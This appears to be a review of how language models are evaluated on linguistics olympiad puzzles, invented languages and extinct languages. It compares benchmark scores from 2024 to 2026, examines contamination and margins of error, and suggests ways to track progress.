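The explanation raised scores by 9 to 17 points. This does not necessarily contradict the Kalamang result, because in *LingGym* the model gets one relevant passage and only has to recognise the right word. With the Kalamang book, it has to find the relevant rules among hundreds of pages, apply several at once and write the sentence itself.

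The highest scores in *LingGym* also depend on more than grammar. The English translation isn't blanked out, so it often reveals what the missing word means. For Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, adding only the translation to the sentence raised the score from 43.6% to 68.5%, while adding only the explanation raised it to 55.8%. Some of the remaining mistakes show that meaning alone isn't always enough to pick the right word. In a sentence in Ulwa, a language of Papua New Guinea, DeepSeek-R1 chose *maweka* where the answer was *moweka*, though both words mean "also".

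Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Grammar*, tested more directly whether models have trouble applying rules. They used Xibe, spoken by about 30,000 people in north-west China, and Chintang, spoken by about 5,000 in Nepal. Linguists had already analysed the grammar of every test sentence. In one version, the model received dictionary entries and a list of the relevant grammar rules. In the other, it received the same rules as part of a step-by-step analysis that started with single words and combined them into larger phrases. The model had to fill in the meaning at each step before translating the sentence into English.

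The step-by-step version worked better for nearly all the models, by up to 12 chrF points on Chintang. Pei and colleagues also trained models to write such analyses, but this helped less because the models learned the format but often got the content wrong.

The step-by-step version shows the model which words belong together and what role each one plays, while the plain list leaves the model to work this out. The improvement therefore comes partly from the linguists' analysis of the sentence, although Pei and colleagues describe the two versions as containing the same linguistic information. Marking morpheme boundaries helped models with olympiad puzzles in a similar way. The experiment used only open models with at most 31 billion parameters, and larger models may be better at writing their own analyses.

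### New words in a familiar language

A researcher can also use invented words in a real language. The method comes from a test for children. A child who hears "This is a wug" and then says "two wugs" must know the plural rule, because nobody could have taught the child that word. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on the plurals of 30 invented nouns in each of four languages. The invented nouns, such as "bocket" and "rospital", were real nouns with the first consonant changed. Forty native speakers of each language also took the test.

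BERT, an older model, failed in every language. The other five models did about as well as people overall, and better than people in English.

| Language | Speakers | Grammatical complexity | People's accuracy | Models' rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 488 million | 0.41 | 95.7% | 1 |
| English | 1.5 billion | 0.29 | 84.8% | 2 |
| Greek | 12 million | 0.49 | 94.8% | 3 |
| Catalan | 8 million | 0.42 | 90.9% | 4 |

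Pantelidou and colleagues conclude that the number of speakers predicts the models' accuracy better than complexity does. They assume that a language with more speakers also has more training text.

This conclusion rests on very little evidence. The two explanations predict the same order except for Greek and Catalan, because Greek has more speakers but is also more complex. The models did better in Greek, as its larger number of speakers would predict, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). According to the paper, Catalan also has a strong online presence for its size, so it may not have less training text than Greek. Some of the Catalan errors were in spelling, such as *fronjes* for *fronges*, a mistake people also made.

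Even without the comparison between languages, the test shows that prior exposure matters. The prompt contains only one example of a plural, so a model that forms 30 plurals correctly must have learned the rules of Catalan or Greek beforehand. New words stop a model from recalling the answers, but it can still apply rules it already knows from the language.

### Invented languages that models have seen

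Many invented languages are old enough to be in the training data. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) contains sentences in 21 of them, including Esperanto, Klingon from *Star Trek* and Tolkien's Quenya. In the main test, 12 models translated to and from English without any examples or grammar, so the test measures what the models already know.

The models, most of which had open weights, did much better with invented languages whose vocabulary is based on real ones. They averaged 35.2 on chrF++ when translating these languages into English, compared with 14.5 for languages whose words were made up from scratch. The reason is that the borrowed words usually resemble the originals. In Interlingua, for example, "all human beings" is *tote le esseres human*. Volapük was an exception. Its words also come from real languages, but its inventor changed them so much that they are hard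 to recognise.

Jeong and colleagues also estimated how much of each language was in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model whose training text anyone can search. More exposure correlated with better translation for languages with borrowed vocabulary (0.73 in one translation direction and 0.56 in the other), but not for languages with vocabulary made from scratch. A model can evidently be trained on some text in a language without learning much of it. But OLMo 2 is fairly small, and larger models may retain more.

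With enough training, a model can learn these languages too. Jeong and colleagues trained a small model on about a million tokens of Klingon sentence pairs, and its score for translating into Klingon rose from 7.9 to 56.5. Its scores on languages with made-up vocabulary hardly improved during the first 16,000 tokens, which is far more text than an olympiad puzzle contains. Learning from a parallel corpus is therefore quite a different task from solving a puzzle.

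### Languages invented for a test

A researcher who invents a language can be sure that it's new to the model. Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes (2023), in *Large Linguistic Models*, created 30 small sound systems, each with 40 made-up words and one rule to discover. In one of them, fricatives (consonants such as *f*, *z* and *h*) become long between vowels. The long consonants are written double, as in *affo*, *uvvilis* and *pozzija*, while the fricatives in *hao* and *kurx* stay single because they aren't between vowels. The models had to state which sounds change, what they change into and where the change happens.

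Three linguistics students marked the rules. In a version of the paper revised in 2025, OpenAI's o1 correctly stated where the change happens in 19 of the 30 systems, while the three older models did so in fewer than 14%. Apart from GPT-3.5, the models did about equally well on the other two parts, identifying which sounds change and what they become. The prompt had already listed the relevant sounds, so stating where the change happens is the most informative part of the test.

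The words have no meanings, so o1 couldn't have translated them from memory. But many of the rules are common in real languages, so a model trained on linguistics textbooks may have already learned them. Beguš and colleagues therefore included some rules that are rare or unnatural, such as one that makes consonants voiced at the end of a word, when real languages usually do the opposite. o1 solved some of these as well, which makes it more likely that it found the patterns in the data.

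Most tests with invented languages provide the rules instead. In *The Gold Medals in an Empty Room*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed a language called Camlang, with a grammar book and a dictionary of 1,511 entries. The word *lichéwcymyśür*, "when you are answering", has seven morphemes, and sound changes alter all of them, so a reader can't look them up in the form they take in the word.

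Liu and colleagues translated everyday common-sense questions into Camlang and gave the models both books. GPT-5 got 98% right in English but only 47% in Camlang. A person who used the same books got 87%, which shows that at least one person could learn enough from them to answer most of the questions. Liu and colleagues take the results as evidence of a fundamental gap between models and people, but they tested only one person, and the results are from 2025.

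GPT-5's 47% could overstate how much of the grammar it had mastered, because the test was multiple-choice and a few recognised words may be enough to guess the answer to a common-sense question. People who checked the models' reasoning found that most correct answers came from matching words with the dictionary. GPT-5 followed some of the grammar, but not consistently.

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues removed the examples as well. They described the rules of fictional languages in plain English, asked models to use them, and gave each model 50 attempts at each rule. The rules included combinations that are rare or unknown in real languages, so imitating familiar text would often produce the wrong answer. The models' answers usually shifted towards what the instructions required, and some translations matched the answer key exactly.

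This is clearer evidence than the Kalamang scores that models can follow a written rule, because there were no example outputs to copy. It also came from older models, such as GPT-4o. But performance varied widely between models and rules, and the experiment didn't test whether a model could find the rules itself.

### How natural should an invented language be?

The more an invented language resembles real ones, the more a model can use what it has learned about them. Liu and colleagues accept this trade-off in Camlang. They chose only grammatical features that occur in real languages, such as the vowel harmony of Turkic languages and the changing initial consonants of Celtic ones, and combined them in what they believe is a new way. A model trained on text about Turkish may handle Camlang's vowel harmony more easily than a person who has never read about Turkish. Liu and colleagues also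 made 42 words in the dictionary recognisable, such as *rajdiw* for "radio", but these are less than 3% of its words.

They reject unnatural rules because both people and models might fail at them for reasons unrelated to language learning. This is a good argument when comparing a model with a human language learner, but it's less persuasive when testing whether a model can follow unfamiliar instructions, which was the aim of Zimmerman and colleagues.

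*RELIC* (2025) goes furthest towards artificial languages. A program creates a random grammar and then sequences of symbols, about half of which follow it. The model gets the grammar and has to decide whether each sequence follows it. The paper's own set of grammars is fixed, but the program can create a new one for every test, so leaked answers needn't be a problem. However, the sequences have no meaning, so a high score would be weak evidence that a model can work out how a language marks possession or the past tense.

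Models can also help to invent languages that more closely resemble natural ones. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (Taguchi and Sproat, 2025) describes a system that builds a language in stages, from sounds to a grammar handbook, and uses it to study models' knowledge of language in general. Such a system could make new tests easier to produce. However, the language might use patterns that the model and similar models have already learned well, so someone would need to check that it was as unfamiliar as it looked.

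### Extinct languages are a poor source of new text

The main difficulty with extinct languages is that nobody can collect new sentences from native speakers. Researchers must divide up the surviving texts, which often repeat the same phrases. Toutou, Harb and Basta (2026), in *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation*, show how much this can distort a score. An earlier study had reported a BLEU score of 61.5 for translating Egyptian hieroglyphs into German, but they got only 37.0 when they tested its released model.

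While looking for the reason, they found that 16 of the 50 German answers in the test also appeared in the training data. On those 16 sentences, their highest-scoring model had a BLEU score of 83.8, compared with 37.3 on the other 34. Most of the repeated answers are short medical instructions such as *Werde gekocht* ("be cooked"), which occurs 87 times in the training data.

Short stock phrases are probably easier to translate anyway, so memorisation may not explain the whole difference. Memorisation was also hard to remove. When Toutou and colleagues took out every document that had supplied a test sentence and retrained the model, its score on the repeated answers fell by less than five points. Eight of those answers also appeared in other documents.

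These were translation models trained on Egyptian, so the results don't show how much Egyptian a general chatbot has learned. Nobody seems to have directly measured how much Latin, Old English or Egyptian text the leading models were trained on. Jeong and colleagues' search of OLMo 2's training text would work for extinct languages too, but only with open models like OLMo 2. The search would also need to cover grammars, translations and commentary, since a model can learn a lot about an ancient language from modern books.

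Training on other languages may also help a model with a language it has never seen. *Filling the Gaps in Ancient Akkadian Texts* (2021) tested how well models could restore missing signs in texts from ancient Mesopotamia. A model trained on many other languages, with no special training on Akkadian, did about 10% better than one trained only on Akkadian. Akkadian is related to Arabic and Hebrew, which may be part of the reason.

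Respelling the language, as Khouja and colleagues did with a puzzle on extinct Umbrian, can limit both kinds of knowledge.

### How the tasks compare with olympiad puzzles

The table compares these tasks with an unpublished olympiad puzzle.

| Task | Is the language new to the model? | Are the data sufficient? | Must the model infer the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished olympiad puzzle | Not always | Yes, setters check this | Yes |
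| Kalamang from one book | Doubtful now that the grammar is online | Not always, since words may be missing | It can infer, follow or copy |
| *LingGym* | Often not | Depends on the version | Mostly not when it gets the explanation |
| Plurals of made-up words | No, only the words are new | No | No, it must already know them |
| Sound systems of Beguš and colleagues | Yes, until models train on them | Yes, if the 40 words allow only one rule | Yes |
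| Camlang | Yes, while the books stay private | Largely, judging by one person | No |
| Described rules of Zimmerman and colleagues | Yes | Yes, if the description is complete | No |
| *ConlangBench* translation | Often not | No | No, it relies on prior knowledge |
| Hieroglyphic translation | No, the models train on it | Not guaranteed | It learns from thousands of examples |

Only the sound systems match the puzzles on all three counts, and they do better on novelty. But they are much narrower, because each has one rule and no meanings to work out. An olympiad puzzle can require a solver to divide words into morphemes, match the morphemes with meanings and combine several rules in one answer.

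A new puzzle in a newly invented language would combine the advantages of both. UKLO has already used invented languages, and a setter could make one as varied as a real language. The setter would still have to check that the examples support only one explanation. This might be harder than with a real language, where a grammar or a speaker can settle the correct form. For Camlang, four linguistics students looked for gaps and contradictions in the rules during three rounds of trial translation.

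Researchers could also use a language of this kind to measure inference separately. They could give a model only the examples in one test and the examples with the rules in another, with the same questions in both. If the model did well only with the rules, its main difficulty would be finding the rules. If it did badly both times, it would also have trouble applying them. Camlang has some of the necessary material, because its grammar book gives samples of the language as well as the rules.

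## Can puzzle scores track progress in AI?

In 2024 the best model correctly answered about a quarter of a set of IOL questions, and in 2026 a model earned a gold-medal score on the contest's new problems. Puzzle scores clearly show progress, but they are less useful for measuring how fast it happened, because nearly every score comes from different puzzles marked in a different way.

### The record since 2024

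The table gives the best result from each of the main tests.

| Published | Puzzles | Best model | Conditions | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | *Linguini*, 894 IOL questions | Claude 3 Opus | Public puzzles | Exact match, by question | 24.05% |
| 2025 | 64 Rosetta Stone puzzles from *modeLing* and *LingOly* | GPT-4o (2024) | Public, screened for prior knowledge | Answers correct | 49% |
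| 2025 | Two parts of the IOL 2025 team problem | GPT-5 Pro | Screenshots, no web search | Answers correct | 8 of 98 |
| 2025 | *LOBSTER*, 96 IOL problems | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Public, average of five attempts | Answers only | 38.5% |
| 2026 | *LingOly-TOO*, 82 UKLO puzzles | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Disguised | Exact match, averaged by puzzle | 48% |
| 2026 | 53 UKLO Rosetta Stone puzzles | Gemini 3 Flash | Public, default settings | Exact match on puzzles attempted | 74.7% |
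| 2026 | *Linguini*, 160 groups of questions | GPT 5.6 Sol | Public, high reasoning effort | Exact match, apparently by group | 33.8% |
| 2026 | IOL 2026 individual contest | Claude Opus 4.8 | Unpublished, high reasoning effort | Jury marks | 79.5 of 100 |

The table starts in 2024, with chatbots. It leaves out Şahin and colleagues' 2020 results on *PuzzLing Machines* because some of their systems were translation programs that learned only from a puzzle's own examples, which makes them a poor baseline for later models.

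The record of linguistics puzzle scores stops with models from the summer of 2026. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores on a different kind of puzzle, dates Claude Opus 5 to 24 July, two days before the IOL began, so Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's newest model by then. There seem to be no published linguistics puzzle scores for Opus 5, or for the newer GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. WMT's *Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (2026) scheduled a new round of the competition that Kocmi and colleagues ran in 2025, with a conference in late October. If the new round kept the linguistics puzzles, it may provide some of the missing scores.

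### Which scores can be compared?

The *Linguini* scores of 24.05% in 2024 and 33.8% in 2026 are not good evidence of slow progress, because they seem to count different things. The first is the share of individual questions answered correctly, 215 of 894. The second seems to be the share of question groups with every answer right, because the test has 160 groups and all the exact-match scores that Sánchez and colleagues report for it are multiples of 1/160. If so, GPT 5.6 Sol got every answer right in 54 groups.

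*Linguini*, the 2024 paper, gives enough detail to work out a comparable figure for Claude 3 Opus. For an experiment on changing the script, it used the 17 groups on which this model had scored at least 75%, and it lists the original scores for 16 of them. Nine of those scores are 100%. The remaining group, on English Braille, has no listed score, so Claude 3 Opus completed nine or ten groups, or about 6% of all the groups. By this measure, the best score rose from 6% to 34% in two years.

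This is the longest like-for-like comparison in the record, but *Linguini* has been public since 2024, so newer models may have memorised some of the answers. A script that tidied up the model's answers also raised the 2026 score. Without the script, GPT 5.6 Sol scored 26.9%, still more than four times the 2024 figure.

*LingOly-TOO* has the most comparable series of scores, because Khouja and colleagues gave several models the same disguised puzzles and the same prompt, and marked their answers by the same rule. OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, scored 31% at its high reasoning setting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February, scored 44% with reasoning, and GPT-5, from August, scored 48%. The series ends about a year before the gold-medal result. The puzzles went online in March 2025, so GPT-5 could have seen some of them. Testers could partly fix this problem by generating new respellings from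 the same rules.

Scores on the same puzzles may not be comparable if studies average them differently. Garnham and Shareghi also used *LingOly-TOO*, but they counted every question part equally, whereas Khouja and colleagues averaged over puzzles. UKLO's two hardest levels supply 72% of the parts, so counting by parts gives hard questions much more weight. DeepSeek R1's 29.9% in Garnham and Shareghi's study therefore doesn't belong in a series of scores averaged over puzzles.

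Gemini 3 Flash's 74.7% isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's 48%, because the 53 puzzles in Gemini's test were undisguised and all in the Rosetta Stone format, and Gemini could answer 27% of the questions with no examples. On the same test, GPT-5.4 scored 43.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 39.7%. GPT-5.4's score doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse after GPT-5. Majmudar and Filatova ran the test with each company's default settings, which may have given GPT-5.4 little time to reason, and o3-mini's score on *LingOly-TOO* more than doubled between its low and high reasoning settings. Claude's figure leaves out 13 puzzles that it didn't answer, and counting those as zero lowers its score to 31.3%.

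UKLO contestants averaged 48.4% on these 53 puzzles, according to Majmudar and Filatova, who used the results from the hardest level at which UKLO set each puzzle. Gemini scored well above the contestants, and the other two models scored below them. However, UKLO's markers give partial credit, while the models were scored by exact match, so the comparison probably favours the contestants.

The jump from GPT-5 Pro's result on a 2025 IOL problem to Claude Opus 4.8's gold-medal score a year later suggests progress, but the two trials were too different to compare directly. A proper comparison is still possible if OpenAI keeps GPT-5 Pro available. The model came out before the 2026 problems were published, so a researcher could test it on them without web access and have the same jury mark the answers.

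### How much could be chance?

A score on a small set of puzzles depends partly on which puzzles happen to be in it. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent items right, the 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

At a score of 50%, the margins for some of these tests are as follows.

| What counts as one item | Number | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A task at the 2026 IOL | 14 | ±26 points |
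| One of the 53 UKLO puzzles | 53 | ±13 points |
| A *LingOly-TOO* puzzle | 82 | ±11 points |
| A *Linguini* group | 160 | ±8 points |
| A *LingOly-TOO* question part | 1,005 | ±3 points |

The two figures for *LingOly-TOO* are very different because the answers within a puzzle are not independent. A model that misses a plural ending will get every question that needs it wrong. If all the answers in a puzzle stood or fell together, the test would be worth only 82 items. If they had nothing to do with one another, it would be worth 1,005. For cases in between, with *m* parts per puzzle and a correlation of *r* between them, the number of parts shrinks to

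effective number = total parts / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

*LingOly-TOO* has about 12 parts per puzzle. If scores on parts of the same puzzle had a correlation of 0.3, for example, the test would be about as precise as one with 230 independent parts, with a margin of error of 6 or 7 points. The 4-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 could then easily be due to chance, although the comparison is somewhat more precise than that margin because both models answered the same puzzles.

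The 26-point margin for the IOL is too wide in one respect, because it was calculated as if each task were either right or wrong, when most earn partial credit. The jury's marks allow a more direct estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 10.5 and 19 out of 20 on each of the five problems, and this spread implies a margin of about 21 points on its total of 79.5. Its expected total on another five problems of the same kind could therefore be anywhere from about 58, roughly the silver cutoff in 2026, to full marks.

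This matters when comparing scores from different years. If each year's total has a margin of error of 21 points, the difference between two years has a margin of about 30. It doesn't cast doubt on the gold-medal score, because the students faced the same five problems.

Comparing solvers on the same problems removes some of this noise, because a hard problem lowers everyone's marks. Opus beat the average contestant by 42.6 points, with a margin of error of about 17. It beat Gemini 3.6 Flash by 19 points, with a margin of error of about 16, so that lead is only just larger than chance could explain. On the much larger *Linguini*, Gemini led Opus by 50.8 to 43.7 on the combined score that Sánchez and colleagues use.

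### Verdicts that did not last

Researchers have repeatedly concluded that models couldn't do these puzzles, and newer models have made those conclusions out of date. After the 2025 trial, yongzx gave GPT-5 Pro no chance of a gold medal and wrote that solving the IOL without outside help would be "a milestone for reasoning generalization". In November 2025, Kocmi and colleagues reported "persistent challenges in reasoning". In the final version of their paper, from March 2026, Khouja and colleagues stressed that no model had scored above 50%. The gold-medal result came out that August.

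These were mostly fair descriptions of the models tested, but papers appear well after the models they test. GPT-5 was seven months old when the final *LingOly-TOO* paper appeared, and a reader could have mistaken its score for the best that current models could do. A paper that reports a failure should give each model's release date next to its score, and readers should treat the result as a lower limit on what the newest models can do.

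yongzx also offered an explanation for GPT-5 Pro's failure. Training a model to reason about mathematics seems to help with other technical subjects but much less outside them, and linguistics would be one of the subjects left out. A year later this no longer held a leading model back, though it's not clear why. General reasoning may have improved enough to carry over to linguistics, or companies may have started training on this kind of task. Sánchez and colleagues think that linguistic puzzles are still not a typical part of training, but for proprietary models they can't check.

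### The gap between proprietary and open models

The 2026 results also show how far open models lagged behind proprietary ones at the time of testing. The table shows the leading models on the new IOL problems and on *Linguini*. Both columns give the geometric mean of exact match and chrF after the answers were tidied up. The two columns can't be compared because exact match seems to work differently in each.

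| Model | Type | IOL 2026 | *Linguini* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Proprietary | 75.1 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Proprietary | 56.4 | 50.8 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | Proprietary | 52.2 | 51.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open, large | 45.2 | 28.8 |
| GLM 5.2 | Open, large | 45.0 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open, large | 41.0 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Open, mid-size | 39.8 | 25.2 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | Open, large | 39.2 | 35.6 |
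| Glimmer 30B | Open, mid-size | 38.4 | 22.9 |

Sánchez and colleagues conclude that open models lag far behind. They do lag far behind Opus, which beat the best open model by 30 points on the IOL problems. But GPT 5.6 Sol beat that open model by only 7 points, well within the margin of error for so few tasks. On *Linguini*, the lowest proprietary score was 8 points above the highest open one. All three proprietary models beat all the open ones on both tests, so the gap is probably real, but its size depends heavily on Opus's result on the five IOL problems.

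The gap between open and closed models also seems to have narrowed since 2024. That year the best open model on *Linguini*, Llama 3 70B, got 8.84% of the questions right, or 37% of Claude 3 Opus's score. In 2026 the best open models got 19.4% of the groups right, or 57% of GPT 5.6 Sol's score of 33.8%. The switch from scoring questions to scoring whole groups can't explain this, because it normally makes the weaker model look worse by comparison.

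Some of the fastest progress was among the mid-size models. Qwen 3.6 27B scored 26.7 on the IOL problems with reasoning turned on, and its successor of the same size, Qwen 3.8, scored 39.8. On *Linguini*, they scored 15.9 and 25.2. Sánchez and colleagues had combined the answers of four mid-size models, including Qwen 3.6, and treated the resulting score of 33.5 as an upper limit on what such models could achieve. Qwen 3.8 and Glimmer each beat that on their own. In the paper's discussion, Sánchez and colleagues still name Gemma 4 31B, with 23.2, as the best mid-size model, which was out of date before the paper came out.

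The secrecy of the problems rules out a leak for models that were already finished in July, but not for Qwen 3.8. ARC Prize lists it under 14 August 2026, nearly three weeks after the IOL began, and the problems may have been online by then. A leak is still unlikely, because there was little time to train on them.

The jury didn't mark any of the open models in the table. The two nearest systems that it did mark were the four-model combination (33.5 on the automatic score, 20.3 from the jury) and Gemini (56.4 and 60.5). A straight line between them gives rough estimates of about 41 jury points for Kimi K2.6 and 31 for Qwen 3.8. An honourable mention required 35.3, so the best open models may already have been close to the middle of the field.

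### Mathematics, programming and ARC-AGI

AI systems reached the same milestone in mathematics a year earlier. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored the full 42 in July 2026.

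The lag between the two subjects may be shorter than a year. OpenAI hadn't released the model behind its 2025 mathematics result, and when yongzx gave the same problems to the publicly available GPT-5 Pro, it solved only about half of them. The linguistics result came from a commercial model with an ordinary prompt. Comparing only publicly available models would therefore shorten the lag.

Vals AI, which runs its own tests of models, tests programming with problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both score 100%. Each score is an average over three years of contests, with six problems a year, so one unusual set affects it less. A linguistics test could also average several years of contests, but only the newest year's problems would be safe from memorisation.

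ARC-AGI is the benchmark most similar to the linguistics puzzles, because its solvers also have to discover the rules. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The third version consists of small games without instructions. Four models have scores on both ARC-AGI and the 2026 IOL.

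| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | IOL 2026, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.2% | 60.4% | 56.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 87.5% | 42.4% | 39.8 |
| Inkling | 79.5% | 36.5% | 34.1 |

The ARC-AGI scores for GPT 5.6 Sol are those that ARC Prize gives for the GPT-5.6 family as a whole. The other three models rank in the same order on both kinds of puzzle, but GPT beat Gemini by 32 points on ARC-AGI-2 and finished slightly behind it on the IOL problems. The IOL difference is small enough to be chance, but GPT's 32-point lead evidently did not carry over. Skill at finding rules in grids therefore doesn't guarantee equal skill at finding them in languages. The best scores on the linguistics puzzles were also further from the maximum than those on either version of ARC-AGI.

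The room for improvement on a test can disappear quickly, as it did on ARC-AGI-3 in eight weeks. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in ARC Prize's entry for 9 July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, and GPT-6 scored 99.95% on 2 September. An annual contest would have recorded one score before this rise and another long after it. The 2026 IOL took place before most of the rise, so its scores probably understate what the leading models could do by the end of the year.

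### What would make the puzzles a better yardstick?

Unlike most AI tests, the olympiads produce new problems every year and hundreds of students attempt them, so testers have a human score for each problem without recruiting anyone. A model's rank among the contestants is easier to compare across years than its raw marks, because rank adjusts for how hard the paper was. But the IOL has grown over the years, and Sánchez and colleagues describe a recent surge in training materials, so fourth place was probably harder to earn in 2026 than in 2016.

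UKLO's difficulty levels let one test measure both weak and strong models. On *LingOly-TOO*, the leading models of 2025 got most answers right at the easiest level but fewer than a third at the hardest. Reporting each level separately would show where progress is happening, although the easiest level has only 60 question parts in their original spelling.

The maximum score is not far above the best students' scores, because the setters write problems that a teenager can solve in an afternoon. Opus would already have finished fourth, 20.5 points below the maximum. Once models regularly get full marks, their scores can no longer be used to rank them. Testers could then measure how little hardware and time a model needs to reach a given score. The IOL-AI Challenge has begun to do this by strictly limiting both. The jury gave its winner 5.9 points, so that version should remain useful for longer.

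Training on puzzles is harder to manage. It did not improve the small models in the IOL-AI Challenge, but a large company could generate far more practice puzzles than any team there had, and a program can check most of the answers. This would be legitimate, since students also practise on past papers, but a higher score would then partly reflect practice at one kind of task and would be weaker evidence of general progress in AI.

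Testers could deal with many of these difficulties simply by running a few older models on each year's new problems alongside the latest ones. An older model can't have seen the new problems, and any change in difficulty from year to year affects both models, so the gap between them would measure progress directly. Open models such as Kimi K2.6 are the best choice, since anyone can keep a copy, whereas a company can withdraw a proprietary model at any time. If the 2027 jury marked Kimi K2.6 along with that year's leading models, the record would have its first properly matched comparison on unpublished problems.
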